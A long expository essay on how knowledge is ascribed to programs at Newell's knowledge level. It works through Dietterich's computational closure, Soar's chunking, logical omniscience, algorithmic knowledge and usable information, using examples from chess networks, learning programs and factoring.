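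The check covers only the next move. An opponent can still steer the game towards a position where the player must repeat or lose, and Ruoss and colleagues say that their player cannot plan ahead to reduce this risk. Newell ascribes knowledge to a whole agent, so we can say that the player as a whole knows about repetition when the next move would cause it, although the network inside it still does not.

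The network's training also removed the other remedy, a preference for quick wins. Stockfish reports how many moves it needs to force checkmate, but Ruoss and colleagues recorded all such cases as a 100 per cent chance of winning. In one game, a smaller version of the network could have forced checkmate in three moves but chose a line that took five. Because several winning plans get similar scores, the player can switch between them and sometimes fails to finish the game. To reduce this, the researchers made the player consult Stockfish when the network rated all of its top five moves above 99 per cent. If Stockfish also rated the five as winning, the player chose the one Stockfish rated highest.

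Another system that plays without searching has the same two weaknesses. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) describes SOLIS, which chooses moves by how well they point towards winning positions in a space it has learnt. SOLIS ignores the earlier moves, and it reached a winning position against Stockfish but then allowed a draw by repetition. It gives a checkmate in one move and a checkmate in twenty the same chance of winning, so it may choose the longer one.

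### Missing the rule or missing the facts

Saying that these systems draw because they don't know the repetition rule would be misleading. Someone who walks up to a chess game halfway through may know the rule and still be unable to tell whether the position has come up before. Explaining the rule again would not help them, because they need to see the record of the game.

To avoid *q* for the right reason, a player needs to know both the rule that a third occurrence is a draw and the fact that *q* has already occurred twice. Newell's definition counts both as knowledge, since an observer could ascribe either one to predict what a player will do. If K means the rule, then it is false that K would help the network, because even a network that had learnt the rule would receive the same input in both games.

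A program that stores all the moves of the game, but has no routine like PERPETUAL to check them, has the opposite problem. It could work out *K*ₕ from the stored moves, but it lacks *K*ᵣ. A programmer can repair it by adding the routine, without changing the program's input. The repair for DeepMind's network had to use information about earlier moves, so Ruoss and colleagues put it in code with access to the game.

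A system given the record of a game will not necessarily use it. Ruoss and colleagues compared their network with GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI language model, and gave it the full list of moves in each game. The language model therefore had the information that their network lacked, but to avoid a repetition it would have had to work out from the list which positions had recurred and take into account that a third occurrence is a draw. Overall it played far worse than their network, with a rating of 1755 against other programs, and solved 66.5 per cent of the puzzles.

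Two engineers who both say "it doesn't know about repetition" may therefore propose different fixes. One might train the network on more games that end in repetition, and the other might add the earlier moves to its input. If the input stays the same, the network can learn from the extra games at most that some kinds of position often lead to repetition, and it still has no record of the earlier moves in the game it is playing.

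### Whether the failure counts against intelligence

In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), Newell defined intelligence as how close a system comes to being a knowledge-level system (quoted in Augusto's *From Symbols to Knowledge Systems*, 2021). He concluded that a system that fails for lack of knowledge has not failed in intelligence, because it can only apply what it knows.

By this standard, the program that misses the combination falls short in intelligence, because it has the rules needed to find it but does not apply them in time. The program that repeats the position may have applied everything it knows. Most spectators would think the second program less intelligent, because few people can see a combination ten half-moves deep, but a player who shuffles a piece back and forth in a winning position looks foolish.

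Newell's definition of intelligence does not require a system to search, either. Augusto reports that Newell distinguished searching for a solution to a problem from searching one's own knowledge for something relevant to it. An agent with enough knowledge can go straight to the solution. DeepMind's network comes close to this in many positions, and skipping the search does not make it less intelligent by this definition.

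Rosenbloom and colleagues separate intelligence from generality, which includes the range of knowledge that a system can acquire and use. DeepMind's network cannot take in the earlier moves of a game. Its inability to detect repetition therefore counts against its generality, and would even if it used the current board perfectly.

Missing knowledge is a weaker explanation for failure when a system can ask questions. Suppose someone shows a language model a chess position and asks for the best move. If the model knows that a third repetition is a draw, and knows that it hasn't seen the earlier moves, that knowledge gives it a reason to ask for them. If it could have asked and didn't, it failed to use knowledge it had, which is a failure of intelligence by Newell's definition.

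## Does a program know everything it could work out with unlimited time?

In Newell's account, a program lacks K only if it would not reach A even with unlimited time and memory. Dietterich used this idea to define everything that a program knows. An observer who watches a program for an afternoon will usually credit it with too little knowledge, because the observer sees only a sample of what it can do, and the program had to choose each action before considering everything relevant to it. Dietterich therefore imagined giving the program unlimited time and memory before it acts. Its computational closure is what it would then do, and the observer ascribes knowledge based on that behaviour. Showing that a program lacks K therefore requires showing that it would never act as if it knew K, whatever resources it had.

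An earlier version of *Learning at the Knowledge Level* (Dietterich 1986) credited an agent with every logical consequence of what it knows, as Newell did. The later version uses computational closure, which depends on the program's own processes. Suppose a program stores the sentences "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man", and can only print a stored sentence on request. It follows that Socrates is mortal, but the program would not print this even if it ran forever. The program therefore knows that Socrates is mortal under the earlier version but not under the later one.

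### Three programs that learn

Dietterich proposed defining learning at the knowledge level as a change over time in the knowledge ascribed to a program, assuming it has unlimited resources. Taken literally, this definition includes forgetting, so he added that the later body of knowledge should preferably be larger. He then applied the definition to three programs that people might say learn.

The first judges whether one object is safe to stack on another. It begins with a general theory from which it can prove the answer for any two objects, but slowly. A trainer shows it a safe pair, in which the upper object has a volume of 3 and a density of 2 and the lower one has a volume of 5 and a density of 4. The program proves that this pair is safe, identifies the features that the proof relied on, and stores a rule that covers every pair to which the same proof applies:

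*x* is safe on *y* if volume(*x*) × density(*x*) < volume(*y*) × density(*y*)

The program can now settle such cases with two multiplications and a comparison. This method is called explanation-based learning, because the program generalises from its explanation of an example. But the program could already have worked out that the trainer's pair was safe, and the example only indicated which proof was worth summarising. With unlimited time the program would give the same answers before and after training, so Dietterich concluded that it had become faster without learning anything new.

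More computation does not always help a program answer a question. In the programming language Prolog, people enter facts and rules as statements of logic. If someone enters that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, Prolog will answer "yes" when asked whether Socrates is mortal. Asked about Homer, it answers "no", which Dietterich took to mean that it doesn't know. More computation would not change that answer, because nothing entered so far implies that Homer is a man. Once someone enters that he is, Prolog answers "yes". This counts as learning at the knowledge level, though few people would call it learning. An observer who knows what Prolog already contained can predict the new answer.

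Ross Quinlan's program ID3 learns to classify objects from labelled examples. In Dietterich's illustration, objects are red or black, small or large, and square or circular, and each is labelled pretty or ugly. After one example, a small red square that is pretty, ID3 classifies everything as pretty. After a second, a large black square that is ugly, it classifies all red things as pretty and all black things as ugly. It could just as well have used size, which also separates the two examples, and it would then have classified a small black circle as pretty instead of ugly.

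There are eight possible objects, so two examples leave six unlabelled. The examples do not imply any one of the 2⁶ = 64 ways to label the rest. To predict which labelling ID3 will produce, an observer has to know that it is biased toward the smallest decision tree (a branching series of questions about an object's features) that fits the examples. That is a fact about ID3's data structures, so the observer is no longer describing ID3 at the knowledge level.

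An observer might try to avoid this by crediting ID3 with prior knowledge. If ID3 already knew that either everything is pretty or everything is ugly, it could deduce from one pretty object that everything is pretty, but the second example contradicts this assumption. Dietterich tried the same approach on AQ11, a similar program that produced rules for diagnosing 15 soybean diseases from 290 examples of diseased plants. He called it absurd, because the observer would have to say that AQ11 knew something about soybeans before it saw any, and had different prior knowledge for every other subject.

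These cases gave him three classes of learning:

| Class | Example | Does the program gain knowledge? | Can an observer predict the result at the knowledge level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol-level learning | The stacking program | No, only speed | Yes |
| Determined knowledge-level learning | Prolog | Yes | Yes |
| Non-determined knowledge-level learning | ID3 | Yes | No |

ID3 also shows that "everything it could work out" includes guesses. Under the definition, once ID3 has its two examples, it knows that all black things are ugly, though nobody told it so and the claim may be false. Newell's use of "knowledge" allows for this, but it means that computational closure can include claims that don't follow logically from what a program has been given, as well as omit some that do.

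How a program is classified also depends on how it uses its results. LEAP, a program that learns to design computer chips, uses explanation-based learning to derive rules from design steps it observes. It could already work out every legal step before training, but afterwards it prefers the steps it has observed, on the assumption that they lead to good designs as well as legal ones. Dietterich counted this as non-determined knowledge-level learning because LEAP could not prove that assumption.

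### Learning without input

Dietterich argued that a program cannot learn at the knowledge level without input. Given unlimited time, a deterministic program that receives no input would reach the same results on Monday as on Friday. Any results it stores in between only save time.

He had held the opposite in 1986, when he imagined a program called HL that generates random strings of bits. If a string can be read as a sentence of logic and is consistent with HL's existing beliefs, HL adds it to them. HL seems to gain knowledge without any input, though the knowledge is worthless. The later version of the theory counts a source of true randomness as input, so HL is no longer a counterexample.

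But suppose HL computes its "random" bits from a fixed formula, as most computer programs do. Then it has no input, so an observer must credit it from the start with every belief it will ever adopt. HL would already know a sentence that it will not generate for a thousand years and has no reason to accept. This is hard to reconcile with any ordinary idea of knowledge. The problem comes from treating what a program will eventually do as something it can already do.

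### LEX and the boundary of the system

LEX, a program by Tom Mitchell, Paul Utgoff and Ranan Banerji, solves integrals in calculus. It has a list of permitted steps, such as moving a constant outside the integral or integrating by parts. At first it has no idea which step to prefer, so it tries every single step, then every sequence of two steps, and so on. One way of integrating *x* cos *x* by parts gives

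∫ *x* cos *x* d*x* = *x* sin *x* − ∫ sin *x* d*x* = *x* sin *x* + cos *x*

Exchanging the roles of *x* and cos *x* produces a harder integral containing *x*² sin *x*. LEX explores both options. After finding a solution, it collects examples of where each step helped and generalises them into heuristics, which are rules about when a step is worth trying.

With unlimited time, LEX's original search would solve every integral that its steps can solve. LEX would therefore print the same solutions before and after learning its heuristics, so Dietterich classed it as a symbol-level learner. This is surprising, because LEX generalises from examples much as ID3 does.

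The result changes if the observer considers only LEX's heuristics module. The module receives examples and produces judgements about whether to apply a given step. It can make these judgements only after training, however long it runs beforehand, so it has learnt at the knowledge level. Someone who watches LEX from outside and allows it unlimited time cannot detect this learning, because LEX outputs only finished solutions, which it could already produce before training.

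Dietterich applied the same division to chess. The rules of chess determine perfect play, so a player with unlimited time would need to know nothing else. A grandmaster's years of study would then be symbol-level learning, a conclusion Dietterich found very unsatisfying. He suggested treating the grandmaster as two systems. One knows the rules and could in principle search every game to the end. The other stores patterns for recognising good and bad positions, and it gains knowledge through study.

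By choosing an extreme boundary, an observer can put nearly any learner in any class. Nothing enters a boundary around the entire universe, so nothing within it counts as knowledge-level learning, while with a boundary around a single memory cell, the cell learns whenever someone stores a new value in it. For boundaries in between, the result depends on the program. If Prolog is one part of a larger program that answers questions about Greek poets, telling Prolog that Homer is a man also changes one of the larger program's answers, so both gain knowledge. LEX's heuristics are different because their judgements affect only how soon LEX reaches an answer.

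One engineer can therefore say that LEX learnt when to integrate by parts, and another that it only learnt to work faster, without disagreeing, because the first is talking about the module and the second about the whole program. If they had the same boundary in mind, they would disagree, and they could settle the matter by working out whether any action that crosses that boundary would change.

### Did chunking give Soar new knowledge?

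Soar is an architecture, a fixed set of memories and procedures on which researchers build problem-solving programs. Its long-term memory consists of rules that retrieve information when their conditions match the current situation. If the rules do not settle what to do next, Soar sets up a subgoal and searches for a way to proceed. It then creates a new rule, which is called chunking. The rule's conditions are the features of the situation that the search used, and its action is to supply the result, so Soar gets the result immediately when a similar situation arises. According to the current Soar manual, chunking compresses hundreds of rule firings into one for some agents.

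*Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) presented chunking as a general learning mechanism. Dietterich accepted that programmers could add it to many kinds of problem solver, but denied that it provided every kind of learning. Chunking stores the results of computations that the program would have carried out anyway, so by itself it guarantees only symbol-level learning.

Much of the evidence from Soar fitted this description. *Varieties of Learning in Soar* (Steier, Laird and colleagues, 1987) described a version that performed about a quarter of the functions of R1, an expert system for configuring VAX computers. Chunking reduced the effort of solving a problem during the first attempt by a factor of 3.6 when Soar began with no knowledge of which steps to prefer, and by a factor of 1.7 when it began with full knowledge of this kind. Later runs on the same task were between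 20 and 200 times shorter, but chunking helped little on different tasks. The gains were large, but they were gains in speed on problems that Soar could already solve.

Rosenbloom, Laird and Newell (1987), in *Knowledge Level Learning in Soar*, replied to such doubts by using chunking to store facts that did not follow from anything Soar already knew. They chose two simple memory tasks, recognising an object Soar had met before and recalling an object on demand.

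Recall is the harder of the two. Suppose Soar sees the string DOG and must produce it later. If Soar copied the string, chunking would make the presence of DOG a condition of the new rule. The rule would produce DOG only when DOG was already in view, so it would be useless for recall. Rosenbloom and Aasman (1990), in *Knowledge Level and Inductive Uses of Chunking (EBL)*, call this the data chunking problem.

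Soar solves this by building the string afresh from letters it already knows. It uses the string in view only to guide its choice of letters, and chunking leaves out information that only guides a search, so the new rule can produce DOG when the string is no longer there. Soar also adds a cue to the rule's conditions, such as "the first word on the list", because otherwise it would recall at once everything it had ever memorised.

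Before seeing the list, Soar could have built the string DOG or CAT, but it had no way to choose between them, even with unlimited time. Its ability to build DOG therefore didn't mean that it already knew DOG. After seeing the list, it gives the right word for the cue. Its computational closure has changed, so this is knowledge-level learning by Dietterich's definition. Rosenbloom and Aasman describe the general case as a generator that can produce every possible piece of knowledge but initially believes none of it. Experience then filters what the generator produces.

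In a later chapter that took the 1987 reply into account, Dietterich agreed that chunking could produce determined knowledge-level learning when Soar accepted input and processed it in this way. He thought that some other simple mechanism might have to supply inductive preferences like ID3's.

Rosenbloom and Aasman tried to supply the induction without changing chunking. Their program learns which objects are "good" from descriptions of their mobility, shape and size. The first good object is wheeled, square and large. The program records these features and the wider classes they belong to, so it records "mobile" as well as "wheeled". The second good object is tracked, elliptical and large, so a good object need not be wheeled or square. The third object, which is not good, is stationary, rectangular and large. The program concludes that good objects must be mobile and can have any shape,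 but leaves open whether they must be large.

Rosenbloom and Aasman called this a compelling demonstration of nondeductive learning, Dietterich's earlier name for non-determined learning. The label is questionable because their program appears to fit an exception that Dietterich reported in 1986 and credited to Benjamin Grosof. If a program considers only a finite list of possible rules, an observer can credit it with knowing that one of them is correct, and can then predict its conclusion by elimination. The program's conclusion about mobility follows logically once we assume that "good" can be defined by one class for each feature.

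Chunking stored the knowledge, and other parts of Soar decided what to store. Dietterich's criticism holds for chunking on its own, but the Soar researchers were right that a system can gain knowledge with chunking as its only learning mechanism. Researchers now similarly disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or makes existing ones easier to elicit.

### How an architecture helps or hinders

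In their later chapter, Rosenbloom and colleagues asked how Soar's architecture affects its use of what it knows. Soar can retrieve some knowledge by firing one rule, or several in quick succession. It can reach other knowledge only by searching in a subgoal. This is slow, but they say it can retrieve anything in the system's knowledge level given sufficient resources. Anything beyond the knowledge level has to come from outside the system. Computational closure does not distinguish between fast and slow retrieval, though the difference matters a lot to anyone using the program.

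Their example of acquiring a task involves both kinds of learning, which in Dietterich's terms are gaining knowledge and gaining speed. TAQ, a system built in Soar, gains knowledge by reading a description of a new task in simple English and memorising it. It can then search the description for knowledge that was unavailable before. When TAQ performs the task and no rule specifies the next step, it consults the description and chunks the result. A rule can supply that step in future, which makes TAQ faster with practice.

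The architecture can also prevent Soar from using knowledge it has. Soar begins a search only when its rules leave the next step undecided or conflict with one another. It cannot directly detect that a clear recommendation is wrong. For example, a delivery agent might have a rule that recommends the motorway, and a notice in its memory from which it could work out that the motorway is closed. Since the rule settles the choice, the agent would take the motorway without searching, however long it had to decide. But if asked whether the motorway was open, it would have no ready answer, so it would search and answer correctly.

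More processing would not make this agent choose another road, but it knows that the motorway is closed, because it acts on that knowledge when it answers the question. An engineer who looked only at the route would wrongly conclude that the agent didn't know this. Dietterich's requirement that a program *never* act as if it knew K guards against this mistake, provided the engineer examines more than one kind of action.

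Another obstacle is that Soar can run its rules but cannot read them. If it stores a description of an object in a rule's conditions, it can recognise the object but not describe it. A programmer could get round this by having Soar build one description after another until its recognition rule fired. With enough time, Soar could then recall any object it could recognise.

### Trying every password

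Now suppose that a thief's program has a copy of an encrypted file, and tries every password of twelve letters and digits until one opens it. With 26 small letters, 26 capitals and ten digits, there are

62¹² ≈ 3.2 × 10²¹

possible passwords. At a billion a second, it would take about 100,000 years to try them all. But with unlimited time the program would open the file, so by Dietterich's definition it already knows the password.

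The definition avoids this result in some similar cases. A program that prints every possible password has not selected the right one, just as Soar had not selected DOG by being able to build it. A program also does not know the password if it has to type guesses into a bank's website, because Dietterich allows unlimited computation only before an action, and each guess is an action and each refusal is input. However long the program computes before its first guess, it has no basis for choosing one password over another. If the bank eventually accepts a guess, the program has learnt the password from the bank's response.

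With the encrypted file, though, the program can check its guesses internally. Newell's theory gives the same result, because the file and the decryption procedure together imply the password, assuming that only one works. The thief needs up to 10²¹ steps to find it, while Prolog needs only a couple to work out that Socrates is mortal. A defender of the definition could still say that the program knows the password in the same way that Prolog knows Socrates is mortal before anyone asks. But the owner of the file relies on the difference in the number of steps, which the definition ignores.

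This definition also ranks chess programs strangely. A short program with only the rules and an exhaustive search counts as knowing how to play perfectly, since chess is finite and the search would eventually find the best move. Google DeepMind's chess network does a fixed amount of computation for each position, so extra time would not change its moves. The network therefore lacks knowledge of combinations that the short program counts as knowing, even though the network plays at grandmaster level and the short program would need longer than a human lifetime to choose its first move.

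### When can anyone tell?

In general, nobody can determine what a program would do with unlimited time. A game player could spend its thinking time running any program *R*, choosing move A if *R* stops and move B if the clock runs out first. With no clock, the player would choose A if and only if *R* eventually stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. So no procedure can decide, for every *R*, whether A is in such a player's computational closure.

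The definition is still useful, because engineers do not need a procedure that works for every program. Dietterich claimed only that we can "often determine" the answer by inspecting how a program works. If Prolog's memory holds only the rule that all men are mortal and the fact that Socrates is a man, we can easily prove that Prolog will never derive that Homer is mortal. DeepMind's network receives no record of earlier moves, so it must treat two games with the same input alike. Neither argument requires running a program for a long time.

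If the program chooses A when it is run, that settles that A is in the closure. Running the program cannot in general show that A is not in the closure, because a program that has not chosen A after a century might still choose it later. An engineer who says that a program lacks K therefore needs an argument from the program's structure, because a long record of failure is not enough.

When such an argument is available, it is useful because it shows that a faster computer or a longer wait will not fix the failure. It does not show that the program is missing a fact, because a fixed network or Soar's delivery agent may fail because it lacks a process for using what it has. The opposite finding, that K is within the closure, is less useful. It shows that the program needs no further input to reach K, but reaching K may take a second or 100,000 years. Before anyone can rely on the program to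 use K, they need to know how much time and memory it will take.

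## How can limits on processing be built into the ascription?

On Newell's account, anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic knows every theorem that follows from them. These theorems include 10403 = 101 × 103, which most people would have to work out, and others that no mathematician has yet proved. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience.

The standard logic of knowledge, which the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka set out in 1962, has the same problem. In this logic, an agent knows a statement if it is true in every possible world that fits the agent's information. Someone who has looked into an empty kettle, for example, has ruled out every world in which the kettle is full. If *q* follows from *p*, then *q* is true in every world where *p* is true. An agent that knows *p* therefore also knows *q*, even if the proof of *q* from *p* takes a thousand pages.

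Contradictions make matters worse because, in ordinary logic, everything follows from a contradiction. An agent with two incompatible beliefs would therefore know every statement and its opposite. Newell acknowledged this and added that, in general, no finite amount of effort will find the contradiction.

Newell also knew that most philosophers had given up the idea that knowing something means knowing all its consequences, because it is easy to think of someone who knows some axioms but not a particular theorem. He kept the idea but treated the knowledge level as only an approximation. Besides the forgotten telephone number, he gave the example of someone who has had little time to study a new set of axioms. The knowledge level predicts poorly what that person will know, but it predicts well that someone who knows arithmetic can add a column of figures.

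Newell saw that calling the knowledge level an approximation could sound like a "general purpose dodge", since anyone can say the same of a failed theory. He replied that AI researchers had a second approximation, the symbol level, to use where the first fails. They already had models of how a program searches through possible solutions and through its own stored data. Someone who wants to know whether a student will prove a theorem by Friday should therefore model the student's search.

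This reply works well when such a model exists. We can calculate roughly when a chess program that examines 100 million lines a second will run out of time. But we seldom have such a model of a stranger or a large neural network, and we can't tell from "she knows the axioms" which theorems to leave out. Several researchers have therefore tried to build the limit into the definition of knowledge.

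### Explicit and implicit belief

Levesque's *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984) distinguishes explicit beliefs, which an agent actually holds, from implicit beliefs, which are everything that would be true if the explicit beliefs were true. Hintikka had mentioned that his own logic could describe what follows from an agent's knowledge, though he did not favour that reading.

Levesque kept possible worlds for implicit belief. For explicit belief he used situations, which, unlike possible worlds, can leave a statement undecided or support both a statement and its negation. An agent explicitly believes a statement if every situation it considers supports that statement.

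Suppose an agent explicitly believes *p*, "the shop is shut", and also "if the shop is shut, we will have no milk". Logicians commonly write the second belief as ¬*p* ∨ *q*, "either the shop is not shut or we will have no milk". A situation that supports both *p* and ¬*p* but leaves *q* undecided supports both beliefs, the second because it supports ¬*p*. If the agent considers this situation, it can hold both beliefs explicitly without explicitly believing that there will be no milk. It still believes this implicitly, because the shop cannot be both shut and not shut in a possible world. For the same reason, an agent in Levesque's logic can hold contradictory explicit beliefs without explicitly believing everything.

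Levesque presented his logic as more practical to compute with than possible worlds. Its main drawback is that it separates explicit from implicit belief by the form of an inference rather than by how much work the inference takes. The agent above may miss a conclusion that almost anyone would draw at once. Yet in his logic, anyone who explicitly believes *p* also explicitly believes *p* ∨ *q*, whatever *q* is, because any situation that supports *p* also supports *p* ∨ *q*. Somebody who believes the shop is shut therefore explicitly believes that either the shop is shut or 10403 is prime, even if they have never heard of prime numbers.

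### Asking the agent's own algorithm

Halpern, Moses and Vardi (1994), in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, brought computation in directly. They divided an agent's state into its local data, *ℓ*, and its local algorithm, *A*. The algorithm takes a statement φ together with the data, and outputs "Yes", "No" or "?". Then:

The agent knows φ if *A*(φ, *ℓ*) = "Yes"

"No" means that the agent does not know φ to be true, though φ may or may not be false. "?" means that the agent cannot compute whether it knows φ. Halpern and colleagues call this algorithmic knowledge, and they keep the possible-worlds definition under the name implicit knowledge.

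One of their examples compares an expert and a novice at blackjack, who may have the same information but use very different algorithms. Suppose they are playing with a single pack and both remember seeing all four aces dealt. It follows that the next card is not an ace, so both know this implicitly. The expert's algorithm counts aces and returns "Yes", while the novice's uses only the cards in hand and returns "?", so only the expert can use the fact when betting.

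The algorithm has to be the one the agent really uses. For any single statement, either an algorithm that always answers "Yes" or one that always answers "No" will be right. A novice could easily run both but wouldn't know which to trust. Halpern and colleagues therefore made the algorithm part of the agent's state.

They call an algorithm sound if its "Yes" and "No" answers are never wrong, and complete if it never answers "?". Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since an algorithm that answers "?" to everything is sound. They connect completeness with expertise, because an expert has to say "?" less often.

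Dividing an agent's history into rounds limits its processing time. The agent's algorithm must return an answer within each round, so a longer computation has to continue over several. Consider an agent that tests whether 10403 is prime by dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and each later prime in turn. It reaches 101, the smaller factor, on its 26th division. If a round allows ten divisions, the agent answers "?" in the first two rounds. In the third it can answer "Yes" to the statement "10403 is not prime".

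If we ask the same agent in the first round whether 10403 = 101 × 103, it can check with a single multiplication and answer "Yes" straight away. The definition therefore avoids logical omniscience, since in that round the agent knows that 10403 is the product of 101 and 103 but does not know that 10403 is not prime, although the second statement follows from the first.

The drawback, as Halpern and colleagues point out, is that algorithmic knowledge has no interesting properties unless we restrict the algorithm. An observer who hears that the agent knows φ cannot infer that it knows anything else without seeing *A*. The definition also doesn't guarantee that what the agent knows is true, since an unsound algorithm may return "Yes" for a false statement, though Newell would still have called that knowledge. It can also be unclear whether something belongs to the data or the algorithm. A cryptographic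 key could be data or part of the decryption procedure, and Halpern and colleagues leave that choice to whoever applies the model.

The definition also considers only what an agent would answer. Soar's delivery agent drives onto a closed motorway but correctly reports the closure when someone asks, so it would count as knowing about the closure. This would mislead an observer trying to predict the agent's route.

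### Information for one purpose but not another

*Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo, 2019) describes an agent by what information it can access in which circumstances. It draws on the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's point that a representation can make information accessible for some purposes and inaccessible for others. In the early 1980s, for example, computer hackers prized reverse phone books, which list entries by number instead of by name. A hacker who had only a number could look up its owner's name, then call and use the name to gain the owner's trust. An ordinary phone book contains the same entries, but finding a number in it could mean reading hundreds of pages.

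People's memories have the same feature. Elga and Rayo imagine Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, Jack replies at once that she is the person in 23-H, but when asked who lives in 23-H, he cannot think of the name. If we say that Jack knows that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, we will wrongly expect him to answer both questions, and if we say that he doesn't, we will wrongly expect him to answer neither.

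Elga and Rayo replace the single answer with an access table. Each row pairs a choice situation with the information that is immediately available to the agent in that situation. To predict what the agent will do, an observer finds the row for its present situation and assumes that it acts rationally on the information there. This is close to Newell's principle of rationality applied one row at a time. The agent that tests numbers by division would have a table like this:

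| Situation | Information immediately available |
|---|---|
| Someone asks whether 101 × 103 is 10403 | It is |
| Someone asks for the factors of 10403 | Nothing relevant |

A row can change without the agent acquiring any new information. Most English speakers know the word "dreamt" and can spell it, but many of them have to think hard when asked for an English word that ends in "mt". Elga and Rayo say that when these people find the answer, something they already knew becomes accessible for a new purpose. Elga and Rayo doubt that these people have learnt anything else.

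An access table does not specify how the agent produces the information. In an analogy that Elga and Rayo borrow from Rohit Parikh, a customer who wants a book quickly may not care whether the seller has it in a warehouse or prints it to order. An observer can therefore assign the same table to two agents that work in completely different ways, which preserves much of what Newell wanted from the knowledge level.

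The main difficulty is deciding how finely to divide the situations. A table with a separate row for every wording of every question would fit all of Jack's past behaviour but predict nothing about a question he had not yet heard. Merging the two rows about his neighbour would restore the single answer that failed. Elga and Rayo ask for a balance between fitting an agent's behaviour and describing it systematically, but they give no rule for finding it. Two observers could therefore reasonably draw up different tables for the same program.

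### Usable information

Explicit belief, algorithmic knowledge and access tables all concern particular statements. Computer scientists also want to measure how much information an observer can extract from data. Mutual information, which Alex Flint tried as a measure of knowledge, ignores how hard the information is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a replacement that takes this difficulty into account.

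They begin with a set *V* of allowed predictors, called a predictive family. A predictor *f* looks at some data *x* and gives a probability to each possible answer. It can also predict without data, which they write as ∅. If the true answer turns out to be *y*, the predictor's penalty is −log₂ *f*[*x*](*y*) bits. This is zero if the predictor was certain of *y*, and one bit if it gave *y* a probability of a half. The observer's uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in *V* can achieve:

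*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) = lowest average of −log₂ *f*[*x*](*y*) for *f* in *V*

*H*ᵥ(*Y*) = lowest average of −log₂ *f*[∅](*y*) for *f* in *V*

The usable information that *X* provides about *Y* is the reduction in uncertainty:

*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

If *V* contains every possible predictor, this equals mutual information.

These averages need a range of cases. If the number were always 10403, a predictor could output "101 and 103" without looking at it, and there would be no uncertainty to reduce. So suppose someone picks two different primes between 100 and 200 at random and shows us their product. There are 21 such primes and 210 possible pairs, so we start with log₂ 210 ≈ 7.7 bits of uncertainty about the pair. No two pairs have the same product, so the product determines the pair, and the mutual information between them is the full 7.7 bits.

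How much of this is usable depends on the observer. Suppose the first observer can recognise two primes printed side by side but can do nothing with their product. It can do no better than give every pair a probability of 1/210, as it would without seeing the number. A second observer can use only the last digit. Since 10403 ends in 3, the primes must end in 1 and 3 or in 7 and 9, which leaves 55 pairs. A third observer can divide, so it can find the two primes.

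| What the observer can use | Usable information about the primes |
|---|---|
| Only a printed pair of primes | 0 bits |
| The last digit of the product | 2.0 bits |
| Division of the product | 7.7 bits |

These figures are averages over all 210 products. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also describes a version for single cases. By that measure, the last digit of 10403 gives the second observer log₂(210/55) ≈ 1.9 bits. The value for a single case can be negative, as it would be if an observer relied on a shortcut that worked for most products but pointed to the wrong primes for 10403.

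Now suppose a program factors each product and prints the result, such as "101 × 103". The first observer can read the printout, so its usable information rises from 0 to 7.7 bits. The mutual information stays at 7.7 bits. A theorem called the data processing inequality guarantees that it cannot rise, because for any function *t*,

*I*(*t*(*X*); *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

The program computed the printout from the product alone, so the printout cannot settle anything about the primes that the product left open.

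Xu and colleagues say that computation can create usable information, in violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says that processing doesn't violate the inequality, because it makes existing information more usable without creating any. The disagreement is mostly about words, since the inequality is a theorem about mutual information, which still obeys it, and usable information is a different quantity.

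This removes two of the objections to Flint's attempts. Turning a recording into a model can now count as a gain, and his orbiting rock no longer scores highly, since no predictor with realistic limits on computation could work out human affairs from its electrons. It also gives sensible results for encrypted files. In Xu and colleagues' main example, intercepted messages have high mutual information with an opponent's plans but almost no usable information for someone who cannot decrypt them. The thief's encrypted file likewise gives an ordinary computer almost no usable information about its password.

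Unlike mutual information, usable information can also differ by direction. Multiplying two large primes is quick, but nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover them from the product, and RSA encryption depends on this. For an observer limited to fast algorithms, the primes provide far more usable information about the product than the product does about the primes.

The subtraction in the formula serves much the same purpose as running a process with a blank multiplication table. A predictor that can multiply gains 0 bits from the table, while one that can only look things up gains a lot. A more capable observer may therefore get less usable information from the same data, because it could already do more without the data.

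The main drawback of this approach is that somebody has to choose *V*. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can contain a lot of information about something but little that is usable, and that how much is usable depends on the predictor as well as the representation. Researchers make this choice when they pick a probe for a neural network. Xu and colleagues consider it an advantage that their measure makes such assumptions explicit. They also prove that one can estimate usable information from samples, with an error that normally shrinks as the number of samples grows, although a very flexible *V* may fit chance patterns in the samples.

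Even a good estimate describes the best predictor in *V*, which may be nothing like the program under study. The result resembles a designer's claim that a table holds K, except that it also limits the process that reads the table. It shows that some process within that limit could extract K, but someone still has to check whether the program contains such a process.

### How much a limited observer can learn

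To calculate usable information, a researcher must first specify what the observer is trying to predict. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, tried to avoid specifying a target. They asked how much structure an observer with limited computing power could learn from data, regardless of how it would later use what it learned.

The observer describes the data in two parts:

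length of description = length of the model + length of the details that the model fails to predict

The observer picks the model that gives the shortest total description of the data, considering only models it has the resources to run. Finzi and colleagues call the information in that model the data's epiplexity, from "epistemic complexity". They use "time-bounded entropy" for the rest of the description, which looks random to this observer.

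Repetitive computer code has little time-bounded entropy and little epiplexity. A list of randomly generated passwords has a lot of time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because there is nothing in it to learn. Pictures of animals contain much more that can be learned, but shuffling their pixels destroys this structure and makes them unpredictable.

Pseudorandom number generators show why the observer's limits matter. A good one expands a short secret number, the seed, into a long string of digits. An observer with unlimited time could find the seed and describe the whole string with a short program. Cryptographers believe that an observer limited to reasonably fast algorithms cannot tell the string from coin tosses without the seed, so for that observer almost all of it is entropy.

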